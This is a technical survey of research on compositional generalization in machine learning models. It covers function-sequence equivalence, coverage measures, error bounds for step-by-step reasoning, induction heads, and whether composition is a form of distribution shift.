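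Two sequences are *composition equivalent* on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set, so equivalence can depend on which inputs are chosen. In the experiments, each string has six different letters, and mode breaks ties alphabetically, so on a fresh string it returns whichever letter comes first in the alphabet. The two orders agree on 58.4% of strings: the 34.8% whose alphabetically first letter is a vowel, and the 23.6% that have no vowels, for which neither order returns a letter.

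To allow for partial agreement, the researchers ran every pair of sequences on 1,000 random strings and linked two sequences if their outputs matched on at least 1% of the strings. Each connected group of sequences became an *equivalence class*. This rule is very inclusive because if A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one class, even if A and C never agree. The 720 possible orderings of six functions fell into only 14 classes.

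### Random tables and string functions

The experiments compare two sets of six functions. The *uniform* set consists of random one-to-one tables, each of which replaces every letter with a different one. Different sequences of these tables almost never compute the same function, and a check on 1,000 strings found no duplicates. The *diverse* set consists of sort, filter and mode, plus "shift" (replace each letter with the next one), "concatenate" (join two strings) and "union" (join them and drop repeated letters). Different sequences of these functions often compute the same function.

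Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers, with three layers and six attention heads, on 100,000 examples. Direct models learned to output only the final string, while step-by-step models also wrote every intermediate one. For each sequence length from two to six, they put a random 80% of the sequences into training and the rest into the test. With all six functions, there were 576 training sequences and 144 test sequences. They counted only exact answers and averaged the scores over five random seeds. The models learned the training examples perfectly and got 90 to 100% right on new strings with sequences from training.

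On new sequences of the random tables, the direct models scored 0% at every length, even with two functions. A 12-layer transformer showed the same trend.

The training data did contain enough information for many of these answers. Suppose "A then B" is held out, while "A then C", "D then C" and "D then B" are in training. Applying "A then C" to a string, undoing "D then C", and then applying "D then B" gives the same result as "A then B", because C and D cancel. The same reasoning completed the table of surfaces and lamps, and it relies on a similar assumption, that the functions act one after another and are reversible. The direct models fitted the training data but learned nothing that let them use this information.

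Adding an identity function, which leaves the string unchanged, made the same kind of model nearly perfect. Six tables and one identity have 5,040 orderings but only 720 different results, because the identity can go in any of seven places without changing the result. Under a random 80/20 split, the chance that a held-out ordering has no equivalent in training is about 0.2⁶, or one in 16,000, so almost all the new sequences in the test compute functions already seen in training. On the diverse set, direct models also did well without the identity, especially with four to six functions.

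The researchers then varied the equivalences directly by swapping sequences between training and test, so that more test sequences had an equivalent in training while the test stayed the same size. For sequences of all six string functions, accuracy rose from about 0% with no shared equivalences to about 80% when all were shared. Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained language model with a billion parameters, showed the same pattern after fine-tuning.

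The rise in accuracy was far from proportional to the amount of sharing. In the appendix, accuracy is 0.4% with no sharing, 10.0% with half, 44.9% with 70% and 78.2% with full sharing. If a model needed only one equivalent in training, half sharing should have given about 39%. Pruthi and colleagues found that small classes did worse even when shared. With the random tables and one identity, a model had to train on four or five of the seven equivalent orderings before it could handle the others.

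The results also depend on how similar two sequences must be to count as equivalent. The next table shows the results as the required share of matching outputs varies from 1% to 95%.

| Required share of matching outputs | Accuracy with no shared equivalences | Accuracy with all shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

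At the 95% threshold, a test sequence can match a training sequence on 90% of strings and still count as new, so the no-sharing column includes many near-duplicates. Pruthi and colleagues prefer the 1% threshold because it removes them. But this makes the test very strict, since the remaining functions hardly ever agree with anything in training. The experiments show that direct models fail on such functions, but they don't establish a natural point at which a function becomes new.

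### Familiar functions in unfamiliar places

The other factor is *module coverage*, which concerns where each function appears. Pruthi and colleagues measure changes in it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{t} q_j(t)\,\ln\frac{q_j(t)}{p_j(t)}$$

Here k is the length of the sequence, and pⱼ(t) and qⱼ(t) are how often function t occupies position j in training and test. Suppose sort comes first in 3/4 of training sequences and 1/4 of test sequences, and mode comes first in the rest. That position contributes ½ ln 3, or 0.55, before averaging. If a function never occupies a position in training but does in the test, the divergence is infinite. A second measure, D_pair, applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring functions.

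With random splits, which keep coverage nearly even, the step-by-step models were nearly perfect on both sets of functions. The researchers then favoured some functions in each position during training and the others during testing. The accuracy of both direct and step-by-step models fell steadily as the position-wise divergence grew. Models that used absolute positions (first, second, third) were more sensitive than step-by-step models that used the distance between symbols, particularly on the random tables. Changes in neighbouring pairs mattered less there, unless some pairs were almost absent from training.

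Strong bias can also reduce variety, because the favoured sequences recur often. In one version of the experiment, the number of different training sequences fell from 360 to 50. The researchers therefore trained comparison models on equally few sequences without the bias. On the string functions, the effect of coverage was smaller after this correction but still significant.

The two factors interact. On the string functions, step-by-step models sometimes gave a correct final answer after incorrect intermediate ones, which suggests they had found a shortcut through an equivalent sequence. On the random tables, which offer no such shortcuts, a correct final answer always came with correct steps. Accuracy also fell faster on the string functions as coverage shifted.

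### Equivalent programs in a coding benchmark

In a more realistic case, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, to predict a program's output. The programs came from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that contains several solutions to the same problem. They chose nine problems with six solutions each. Depending on the condition, the training data included four solutions per problem for zero, five, or all nine problems. The total amount of training data stayed the same.

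Accuracy rose substantially when training included other solutions to the tested problems, and only slightly when it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings did not remove the effect, so the model was not just looking up answers by name. The pattern varied by problem. The model did reasonably well on distanceTraveled only after training on equivalent solutions, but it improved on minLength without them.

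This is weaker evidence than the experiments with small transformers. Some solutions to the same problem may share lines of code as well as a function, while others use entirely different libraries, so the researchers could not control coverage or length. They don't claim that equivalence is the only cause. They also assume that pretraining did not include practice at predicting outputs, and report the model's score before fine-tuning as a check. That score can't rule out that the functions themselves appeared in pretraining, since the solutions come from public coding sites.

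### Whether "unseen" should mean a new function

Pruthi and colleagues propose counting a test sequence as unseen only if it computes a function that no training sequence computes. The usual rule requires only that the sequence itself be new, so a direct model gets credit for compositional generalization when it recognizes a function from training.

The proposal keeps the mathematics of distribution shift but applies it to functions instead of sequences. With sequences as the variable, training and test have disjoint supports in all the random-split experiments, even though the direct models score 0% in some and nearly 100% in others. With functions as the variable, the test set with the identity is almost entirely inside the training support, and the test set with only random tables is outside it. The share of the test set outside the support then comes much closer to predicting the direct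 models' accuracy.

However, a researcher can't determine this variable from the inputs alone. To find out whether two sequences are equivalent, they have to run both and compare the outputs, so the measure requires the correct answers for the test sequences. Compound divergence doesn't use this information, which was one of Moisio and colleagues' objections to it. Under the proposal, we can therefore still speak of a shift, but we have to accept that a shift over inputs was the wrong quantity for these direct models.

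A new function is also not enough for a fair test. If the researchers added a seventh random table that never occurred in training, every sequence containing it would compute a new function, but no learner could get those sequences right. The parts still have to be familiar, so the designer still has to choose them. Novelty of the overall function is an obstacle for a model that outputs only the final result, but the step-by-step models did almost perfectly on the random tables, where every test function was new.

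The direct models arguably deserve some credit, because a model has to learn something about how the parts combine to recognize that moving the identity changes nothing. A lookup table of whole sequences would not contain that knowledge. The proposed definition excludes this ability from compositional generalization. It also doesn't carry over to the grid of colours and shapes, where one naming function applies to every picture, so the blue triangle would never count as unseen.

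### Coverage by substitution

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, also define novelty using outputs, but for pieces of an input within one fixed task. In their main example, one function combines x₁ and x₂, and a second function combines the result with x₃. Suppose that in training, the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) give the same output when followed by e. A learner might infer that the pairs are interchangeable. If training also contains (a, b, g), the learner can then answer for (c, d, g) by substituting (a, b) for (c, d).

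Two pieces of an input are *functionally k-equivalent* if they occur in at least k shared contexts in training and give the same output in all of them. The *k-coverage* of a training set contains every input that can be reached from a training input by repeatedly swapping equivalent pieces. Chang and colleagues use the term "pattern matching" for generalization through these swaps, and argue that a learner that relies on it alone can't be reliable outside the coverage. An earlier version of their paper called this claim the coverage principle.

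They tested it on random functions of 50 symbols with a GPT-2-style transformer. With 5,000 training examples, every test input built from familiar steps was already inside the coverage for k = 1, but the model needed more evidence than that. With 10,000 examples, accuracy was higher and improved sooner for inputs with more shared contexts, while accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at chance, about 2%. Near 20,000 examples, accuracy on the covered inputs jumped to almost 100%.

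Chang and colleagues also prove how much data such a learner needs. For n symbols, the required number of examples grows roughly like

$$n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

For k = 2, the data requirement grows as the number of symbols raised to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the requirement by almost five. The measured exponent was 2.26, and it hardly changed when the model grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

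A variant in which x₂ feeds into both functions was much harder. Two pairs with the same intermediate result are then interchangeable only if they also share x₂, so there is less evidence for each substitution. Even when trained on 50,000 of the about 61,000 possible combinations, the model needed 36,000 passes through the data to reach 96%.

Coverage depends on the description too. If each picture in the grid has a single output such as "red circle", no two colours or shapes give the same output, so no substitution is possible and the blue triangle is outside the coverage. If colour and shape are separate outputs, the blue triangle is inside the coverage. Red and blue are interchangeable for the shape output, because red circles and blue circles are both "circle", so the blue triangle gets the same shape output as the red triangle. The same argument gives "blue" for the colour.

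Chang and colleagues don't claim that coverage limits every learner. A learner can go beyond coverage by using a general property of a function, such as the fact that the order of the inputs doesn't matter, or by reusing one operation in several positions. The additive and multiplicative rules for surfaces and lamps also go beyond coverage. No two of those surfaces are interchangeable, yet either rule determines the missing brightness.

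### When nobody knows the training data

All these definitions compare a test with a training set, but the training sets of large models are mostly secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on.

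Researchers can sometimes use a public data set as a stand-in for a model's training data. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues examined tests of whether CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, connects each attribute with the right object. They compared the attribute-object pairs in each test with those in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. In one benchmark, correct captions overlapped with COCO pairs 79.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the incorrect captions made by swapping attributes, so a model could gain points by preferring familiar pairs. Only 1.2% of the test items had no overlapping pairs, and the ranking of models changed when Peng and colleagues used only items without this imbalance.

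Some smaller models have fully public training data. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) studies two such families, SmolLM and SmolLM2, by indexing the entire pretraining corpus and retrieving the passages most similar to what a model writes. This can reveal close matches in wording or meaning. Showing that no program in the corpus computes the same function as a test program would be much harder, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent.

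Invented words, like the random strings that Sun and colleagues used, are another safeguard, but they replace only the name of a familiar operation. If a test calls sorting "dax" and explains what it means, a model's pretraining data may still include thousands of programs that sort.

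## Solving a new combination one familiar step at a time

Pruthi and colleagues' direct models failed on new sequences of random tables, but their step-by-step models could handle them because training had covered each step.

Consider three functions on strings: "reverse" writes the letters backwards, "rotate" moves the first letter to the end, and "duplicate" writes each letter twice. Training covers five of the six possible orders, and the test asks for the sixth, which is reverse, rotate, duplicate. Applied to "abc", it gives "bbaacc", a result that none of the other five orders produces. A direct model has to output "bbaacc" at once. A step-by-step model can work like this:

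| Step | Function | String received | String written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reverse | abc | cba |
| 2 | rotate | cba | bac |
| 3 | duplicate | bac | bbaacc |

Every row pairs a function with a three-letter string, and each such pairing also occurs somewhere in training. Whether the test has shifted, and by how much, therefore depends on what counts as one item. With strings of three letters and the five training orders equally common, the L1 distance between training and test takes three different values:

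| What counts as one item | L1 distance |
|---|---|
| The whole sequence of functions | 2 |
| A function and the length of the string it receives | 0.8 |
| A function | 0 |

The middle value comes from "duplicate". In training, it makes some strings six letters long before they reach "reverse" or "rotate", which never happens in the test. The shift in the middle row stays inside the training support, so the density ratios are finite.

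### Adding up the errors of single steps

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) derive a bound from this idea. They model chain of thought, or written reasoning, as repeated use of one predictor ψ. At each of T steps, ψ takes the current state, which is the recent text, as input and generates k more tokens (words or pieces of words), which become part of the next state.

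Let Dᵢ be the distribution of states and correct continuations at step i of a correct solution, and Rᵢ(ψ) the risk of ψ on Dᵢ. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that ψ gives to the right token, capped at B and averaged over the k tokens. The risk on the final answer, when the model works from its own earlier outputs, then satisfies

$$R_{\text{final}}(\psi) \le \frac{Bk}{\ln 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i(\psi)$$

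The proof bounds the probability that the first mistake occurs at each step. The model always writes the token to which it assigns the highest probability. Until it makes a mistake, its text is identical to the correct solution and its state is one that Dᵢ covers. At the first wrong token, the model gave another token at least as much probability as the right one, so the right one had a probability of at most 1/2 and a loss of at least ln 2. The average loss over k tokens is then at least (ln 2)/k, so the probability of a first mistake at step i is at most kRᵢ(ψ)/ln 2. The final loss can't exceed B whatever happens after the mistake, and summing over the steps gives the bound.

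A second version covers a predictor ψ̂ learned from n independent examples of each step. Let ψ* be the predictor in the hypothesis class with the lowest total step risk. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{\text{final}}(\hat\psi) \le \frac{Bk}{\ln 2}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i(\psi^*) + 4T\,\mathfrak{R} + 6B\sqrt{\frac{2T\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}\right]$$

In the formula, ℜ is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how closely the losses in the class can match random plus and minus signs on the training sample. The last two terms are the estimation error, which grows like √(T/n) for transformers with bounded weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. Treating each step as a separate learning problem would give T/√n, but one predictor serves every step and can learn from all nT examples. This improvement assumes n examples for every step. If the total number of examples is fixed, longer chains leave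 fewer for each step, and the estimation error again grows in proportion to T.

The bound is loose in practice. With a cap of 4.6 and ten tokens per step, the factor in front is about 66. But Liang and colleagues show that the sum over steps is unavoidable in general. In their example, each step goes wrong independently with probability p and no later step repairs the damage, so the final answer is right with probability (1 − p)ᵀ:

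| Error rate per step | 3 steps | 9 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 97.0% | 91.4% | 36.6% |
| 2% | 94.1% | 83.4% | 13.3% |

A shift that raises the error rate per step from 1% to 2% lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points over nine steps and by 23 points over a hundred steps. A model that checks its work and corrects mistakes could achieve higher accuracy than the table shows.

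The theorem also assumes that each state contains everything needed for the next step, and that the training examples for step i come from Dᵢ. The string example breaks the second assumption if the whole state counts as the input. The state at step 1 includes the question, and the question's list "reverse, rotate, duplicate" never occurs in training, so the first step is out-of-support after all.

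To cover such cases, Liang and colleagues let the training examples for step i come from another distribution Qᵢ. The bound for a given predictor then gains one term per step, inside the same factor:

$$\operatorname{disc}(D_i, Q_i) = \sup_{\psi}\,|R_{D_i}(\psi) - R_{Q_i}(\psi)|$$

This term is the largest change in risk for any predictor in the class. An unfamiliar list makes no difference if every predictor reads only the next function and the current string, but the term can be large if some predictors memorize whole lists. Like Ben-David and colleagues' divergence, it depends on the class of predictors, and it is just as hard to compute.

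### Chains of up to nine steps

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model with about four billion parameters. Their task uses strings of six Greek letters and five operations: the three above, one that swaps letters in fixed pairs, and one that removes consecutive repeats. They fine-tuned the model on chains of different lengths, keeping the total at about 5,000 steps. The table shows the model's accuracy on 500 new chains of each length.

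| Training chains | Intermediate results | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | written | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | written | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | written | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 1 step | not written | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 steps | not written | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 steps | not written | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

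Writing the steps greatly improved accuracy, but accuracy still fell faster on longer chains than compounding errors alone would predict. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, 99.3% accuracy on three-step chains would correspond to an error rate of about 0.2% per step, and accuracy on nine-step chains would be 98%. The actual accuracy was 79.3%, which corresponds to an error rate of about 2.5% per step, more than ten times as high. The steps must have become harder, or at least less familiar. A nine-step question has a longer list of operations, and repeated duplication can produce longer strings. The discrepancy term allows for this kind of shift.

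In another experiment, one operation appeared in training only as a single-step task, while the other four also appeared in chains of three and five steps. When "reverse" was the restricted operation, the model got 87.1% of nine-step chains right if it wrote the intermediate results and 5.5% if it didn't. Accuracy with written results was lowest when "duplicate" was restricted, at 66.7%.

Each written step normally listed the remaining operations and the current string, then the new string and the shortened list. When Liang and colleagues removed the remaining operations and the repeated input, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85.4% to 67.6%. On three-step chains it fell only from 96.9% to 95.6%. They take this to support the assumption that a state must contain all the information needed for the next step. The original question presumably remained in the model's context, though,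 so the information was still available but harder to find. The results also varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points for one of the five operations on seven-step chains.

The same comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, gave similar results. Two models trained on 30,000 worked solutions reached 39.1% and 79.2% accuracy, compared with 8.2% and 19.4% when trained to give only the answer. Choosing training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the training problems belong to the same family as the test problems, so this is a mild shift.

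### Correct steps with a wrong answer

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* argues instead that written reasoning succeeds because models reproduce patterns of reasoning from their training data, so performance should deteriorate as the test moves away from those data. The paper's bound on the test risk grows with the L1 distance between whole examples, so, like Ben-David and colleagues' simplest bound, it is uninformative for a test made up of unseen combinations. The support for the paper's view therefore comes from its experiments.

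These use two functions on strings of letters. F1 moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and F2 is the same as "rotate". The models see only the symbols for the functions, and they write the intermediate string before the answer. The paper distinguishes four levels of novelty:

| Level | Example of training | Example of test | Whole output correct | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
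| In-distribution | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0 |
| Compositional | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| Partly out-of-distribution | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% | 0.17 |
| Out-of-distribution | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0% | 0.30 |

Edit distance, which measures how much correction the output needs, rises steadily with novelty, as the paper predicts. But the share of correct outputs drops almost to zero at the first new combination, so it can't show a gradual decline as novelty increases.

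The compositional level is a problem for the stepwise account, because both functions occur in both positions during training. The models wrote the intermediate step correctly in 100% of test cases but gave the right answer in only 0.01%. According to the paper, they continued the way the most similar training sequence did.

The training data may have encouraged this. In the example, every training sequence that starts with F2 continues with F1, so a model can fit all the training data by always applying F1 after an initial F2, whatever function it has just written down. The four sequences form a two-by-two table with one empty cell, much like the one that both addition and exclusive-or could complete. Liang and colleagues used five operations in many orders, which probably made their models more likely to use the function named at each step.

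The opposite mismatch also occurred. Models trained on F1 F2 and tested on F2 F1 always gave the right answer but never wrote the right intermediate string. The two orders compute the same function, so following the familiar order was enough to get the right answer. With "reverse" in place of F1, the order matters, and the models got both the steps and the answers wrong every time.

The models generally learned the unseen sequence quickly when further training included about 1.5 examples of it per 10,000. This suggests that the models, like the robot policies that needed one demonstration of each task, already had most of what the new combination required.

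The experiments covered models trained from scratch, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and two fine-tuned pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. At the compositional level, the pretrained models got 8.5% and 0.01% of outputs right. After training on sequences of two functions, they also failed on nearly all sequences of three, and even on single functions. They seem to have learned a fixed two-step template from a very narrow data set.

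The paper concludes that distance from the training data matters more than a model's size. However, its experiments only include models of up to 14 billion parameters, and it acknowledges that they exclude large commercial models, whose training data are secret. Those models have trained on far more varied chains of reasoning, so a string puzzle that is new to them as a whole may contain only familiar steps. The experiments show what a network can learn from a narrow training set, but they don't establish an upper limit on what larger models can do.

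### Two steps inside one prediction

A model can compose steps internally, without writing them in its output. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) studied a task in which a transformer composes two steps this way. The model reads a sequence in which a passage occurs twice and has to predict the repeated tokens. After "A B C … A B", for example, it should predict C.

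Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64. In training, the repeated passage was 10 to 19 tokens long and some tokens were much more common than others. In the test, the passage had 25 tokens and all tokens were equally common. Even at the shortest training length, there are 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible passages, which is too many to memorize.

A transformer with two attention layers learned the task and also did well on the shifted test. A one-layer transformer learned only which tokens were common. In the two-layer model, the first layer records at each position the token just before it, so the position of C stores "B". When the model reaches the second B, the second layer finds the position that stores "B" and copies the C there. The part of the second layer that does this is called an *induction head*. Neither layer's step depends on the particular passage.

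For this to work, the second layer has to read what the first one writes. Song and colleagues found that the relevant weights of the two layers suddenly aligned after about 2,000 training steps, just as errors on the shifted test dropped. This resembles Li's condition that an intermediate value must be encoded the same way wherever it occurs.

The variety of the training data mattered here too. When the repeated passages came from a fixed pool of fewer than 740, the model failed to learn the rule within 20,000 training steps. With small pools, it memorized the passages instead.

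Song and colleagues then looked for induction heads in large pretrained models and switched them off. They compared the effect on GSM8K with the effect on 12 GSM8K problems rewritten with new numbers and with strings such as "$#" in place of the names. The models wrote out their reasoning on both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | All heads working | 250 induction heads off | 250 random heads off |
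|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B, GSM8K | 59 | 1 | 50 |
| Llama2-70B, symbol version | 87 | 10 | 76 |
| Llama3-70B, GSM8K | 89 | 51 | 87 |
| Llama3-70B, symbol version | 96 | 51 | 94 |

Induction heads matter for written reasoning, perhaps because each step has to copy results from earlier ones. But the loss on ordinary GSM8K problems shows that they matter for familiar inputs too. The strange symbols also didn't make the problems harder, although the 12 chosen problems may have been easy.

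Simpler language tasks separated the two cases better. In one, a model had to sort objects into sports, plants and animals after seeing some examples. Without induction heads, models still did well when the categories had their normal names, but did much worse when arbitrary symbols replaced those names. Song and colleagues suggest that models can answer familiar prompts from memory but need the composed mechanism for unfamiliar ones.

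### Practising single steps or whole chains

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on single steps is enough for it to solve chains of those steps. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right. The tasks involve five ways of storing data, including lists and search trees. A single-step task is to insert or delete one item, and a composed task is to carry out a series of insertions and deletions and give the final result.

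They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single steps and another on composed tasks. Both copies trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and were tested on lengths up to 30. Training on single steps improved performance on those steps but barely helped with chains that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on chains improved performance on chains, and it worked about as well for single steps as training on them directly. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same asymmetry.

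The gap was widest for a task that splits an array into halves, summarizes each half and later merges the summaries. Every model was nearly perfect on the individual operations, but the score of the model trained on single steps soon fell close to zero on the full task as the arrays grew.

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on the probability of failure:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\varepsilon, \qquad C_T = \sup_c \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}$$

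Here c is the next operation together with its input, and ε is the error rate on single-step tasks. q(c) is how often c occurs in single-step training, and μₜ(c) is how often c occurs at step t of a chain that has been correct so far. C_T, a density ratio summed over the chain, is at least T and equals T only if the single-step tasks match the steps of the chain exactly.

Even then, a low error rate on single steps may not help. Suppose a model has to insert the numbers 1 to 10 into a list and gets every insertion right except the last. Its error rate on single steps is 10%, but it fails on the whole task every time. If its errors were independent and occurred at the same rate, it would fail 65% of the time. If the chain always passes through a step that makes up only 0.1% of single-step training, C_T is at least 1,000, and a model with a single-step error rate of 0.1% could still fail on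 every chain.

When both halves of an array still need processing, the model also has to choose which half to process next. Single-step tasks don't involve that choice, so the bound doesn't apply.

The bound assumes that a model is as likely to get a step wrong on its own as inside a longer problem. He and colleagues call the guarantee optimistic for this reason. The models that wrote down the right function and then applied another show how the assumption can fail.

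The copy of Qwen trained on composed tasks also got more practice, because He and colleagues gave both copies the same number of training updates and each composed task contains several operations. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the total number of steps about equal. Training on three-step chains still worked much better than training on single steps, with 79.3% against 22.3% on nine-step chains, so more practice alone doesn't explain the advantage of whole chains.

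Transfer from chains back to single steps also seems to depend on how a model is trained. The models in He et al. could already follow instructions, and the reward did not require a particular solution format. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on fixed solution templates, it did well on the trained lengths but much worse on longer problems. The two-function models, which also learned a fixed format, could not apply one function on its own.

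A small test with software tools showed the same asymmetry. Training a model on 300 requests that each needed one tool call did not prepare it well for requests that needed several, but training on 300 requests with several calls helped with both kinds. Training on combined tasks helped much less when a new task required a new skill. A model trained to build ordinary search trees improved only slightly at building trees of two-dimensional points, which also requires splitting the points along a chosen dimension, and training directly on that task helped much more.

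## Whether composition reduces to distribution shift

If a model has seen each function in "reverse, rotate, duplicate" but never the whole sequence, whether the input is new depends on whether we count functions or sequences. Li nevertheless states without qualification that compositional generalization is out-of-distribution generalization. This could mean only that every compositional test involves a difference between the training and test distributions. It could also mean that the tests are hard because of this difference or, most strongly, that the ability to compose consists in performing well under such a shift. These readings need separate arguments, because a test could involve a shift but be hard for another reason, and a model could pass the test without having the ability the designer meant to measure.

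### New combinations without a shift

The argument for the weakest reading is that if a combination appears in the test but not in training, the two sets of examples differ. Keysers and colleagues include a change of distribution in their definition. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, review 449 papers on generalization in language processing and write that all the tests they cover involve some shift.

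But two sets of examples can differ even when they come from the same distribution. Take a grid with 1,000 colours and 1,000 shapes, where all million pairs are equally likely, and draw 100,000 training pictures. The probability that a given pair never turns up is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.905$$

If the test pictures come from the same distribution, about nine in ten of them show a new combination of colour and shape, but each colour and each shape has appeared in about 100 training pictures. Most of this test is therefore compositional in the ordinary sense, even though p and q are identical.

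Ordinary learning theory already covers such a case. Let u be the probability that a fresh picture from p shows a combination missing from the training sample. The errors on those pictures are part of the total, so

$$R_{\text{unseen}}(f) \le \frac{R_p(f)}{u}$$

If u = 0.905, a model with a risk of 1% on p has a risk of at most 1.1% on new combinations. The blue triangle has probability zero under p, so u is zero and the bound is useless.

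CFQ's random split is a real example. Its training and test questions come from the same distribution, and both divergences are 0.000, yet about 27% of the query patterns in the test set (queries with names and properties blanked out) never occur in training. The three networks still got 97.4 to 98.5% of the queries right.

The 27% is a share of patterns, not of questions, so the networks' few errors might have fallen mainly on questions with new patterns. A rough count limits the share of those questions they could have missed. CFQ has 34,921 query patterns with at least one question each, and the test contains about 5% of all questions. On average, then, at least 5% of the patterns, or about 1,750, appear in the test. If 27% of those are new, at least 480 or so test questions have a new pattern. The Transformer made about 180 errors on the whole test, so it got more than 60% of these questions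 right even if all its errors fell on them. The weakest network, with about 310 errors, got at least a third right.

Wold and colleagues make a similar distinction using Robert Hadley's 1994 degrees of systematicity. A learner is *weakly systematic* if it can handle new sentences only when training has shown every word in every position the grammar allows. Wold and colleagues call a test of weak systematicity essentially in-distribution, even though its sentences are new.

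A defender can reply that success on random splits is poor evidence of composition, because a model may succeed by exploiting which fragments often occur together. Keysers and colleagues interpret their own results this way, suggesting that the networks had captured the "superficial structure" of the data but not its compositional structure.

Suppose model f has learned the true rule, while model h relies on familiar fragments and therefore answers incorrectly on some set of inputs A. Their accuracies then differ by p(A) on a random test and by q(A) on a shifted one, where p(A) and q(A) are the proportions of each test's inputs that fall in A. If A makes up 1% of ordinary questions, the accuracies differ by one percentage point on the random test, which could easily be noise, but by 100 points on a test consisting only of inputs from A.

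This is a good reason to use shifted tests, but it makes the shift a way to measure the ability more precisely. A researcher could also tell f from h by asking enough random test questions and collecting the few that fall in A. The researcher must change the distribution only when p(A) is zero, as with the blue triangle.

Scoring the new combinations in a random test separately does create a different test distribution, so a defender of the reduction can still call this distribution shift. But the shift can be tiny. In the million-pair example, it removes the seen pairs and raises the probability of each unseen pair by a factor of about 1.1, which would not plausibly explain a model failing badly on the test.

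### Equal shifts with unequal results

The best evidence that a large shift explains the difficulty comes from holding a model fixed and changing the test. Wiedemer and colleagues' monolithic network reproduced familiar sprite pictures well but failed completely on the full range of combinations. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the change of test must have caused the drop. Within CFQ, compound divergence also accounted for most of the variation in accuracy.

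The opposite experiment is to hold the shift fixed and change something else. Many of the results so far have this form:

- Addition and exclusive-or agree on three cells of a table and require different answers in the fourth.
- A network with the overlay rule built in succeeded on the same sprite pictures that defeated the monolithic one.
- Direct models failed on new sequences that computed new functions and did well on new sequences that computed old ones.
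- Step-by-step models handled sequences of random tables on which direct models scored zero.
- A network that treats all verbs alike solved Wold and colleagues' task at 0 bits of entropy, where ordinary networks did poorly.

Smaller changes also affect performance. When Wold and colleagues varied only how a Transformer encodes word positions, the version with absolute positions did better than the other two at every entropy level. They argue that no system could succeed at 0 bits if the language had only one conjunction, because the conjunction and the one verb in the second half would always occur together and a learner could not separate their meanings. Adding a second conjunction makes the task solvable, although the entropy is still zero.

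Moisio and colleagues report an especially clear case using SLOG, a successor to COGS with more tests of new structures. One test contains questions such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?" The correct formula has a question mark in the recipient slot, where one never appears in training. Moisio and colleagues kept the sentences the same but wrote the terms of each formula in two different orders, which doesn't change the meaning because AND joins the terms.

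The models wrote the question mark more than once in 63.2% of their answers when the terms followed the order of the words in the sentence, and in 18.1% with the new order. In the first format, a model has to fill the slot for the thing returned before it has written the term for the jacket. In the training questions, a slot whose filler had not yet appeared always received the question mark, so the models put one there as well. But on a test with relative clauses in subjects, the new order brought a very low accuracy back down to zero.

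The shift part of the error can be written in a form that reconciles the two kinds of experiment:

$$R_q(f) - R_p(f) = \sum_x \big(q(x) - p(x)\big)\,\ell(f(x), y)$$

The first factor is the shift, and the second is the model's loss on each input. The shift part is zero if either factor is zero everywhere. A researcher who fixes f and varies q will correctly attribute the difference in their comparison to the shift, while one who fixes q and varies f will correctly attribute it to the architecture.

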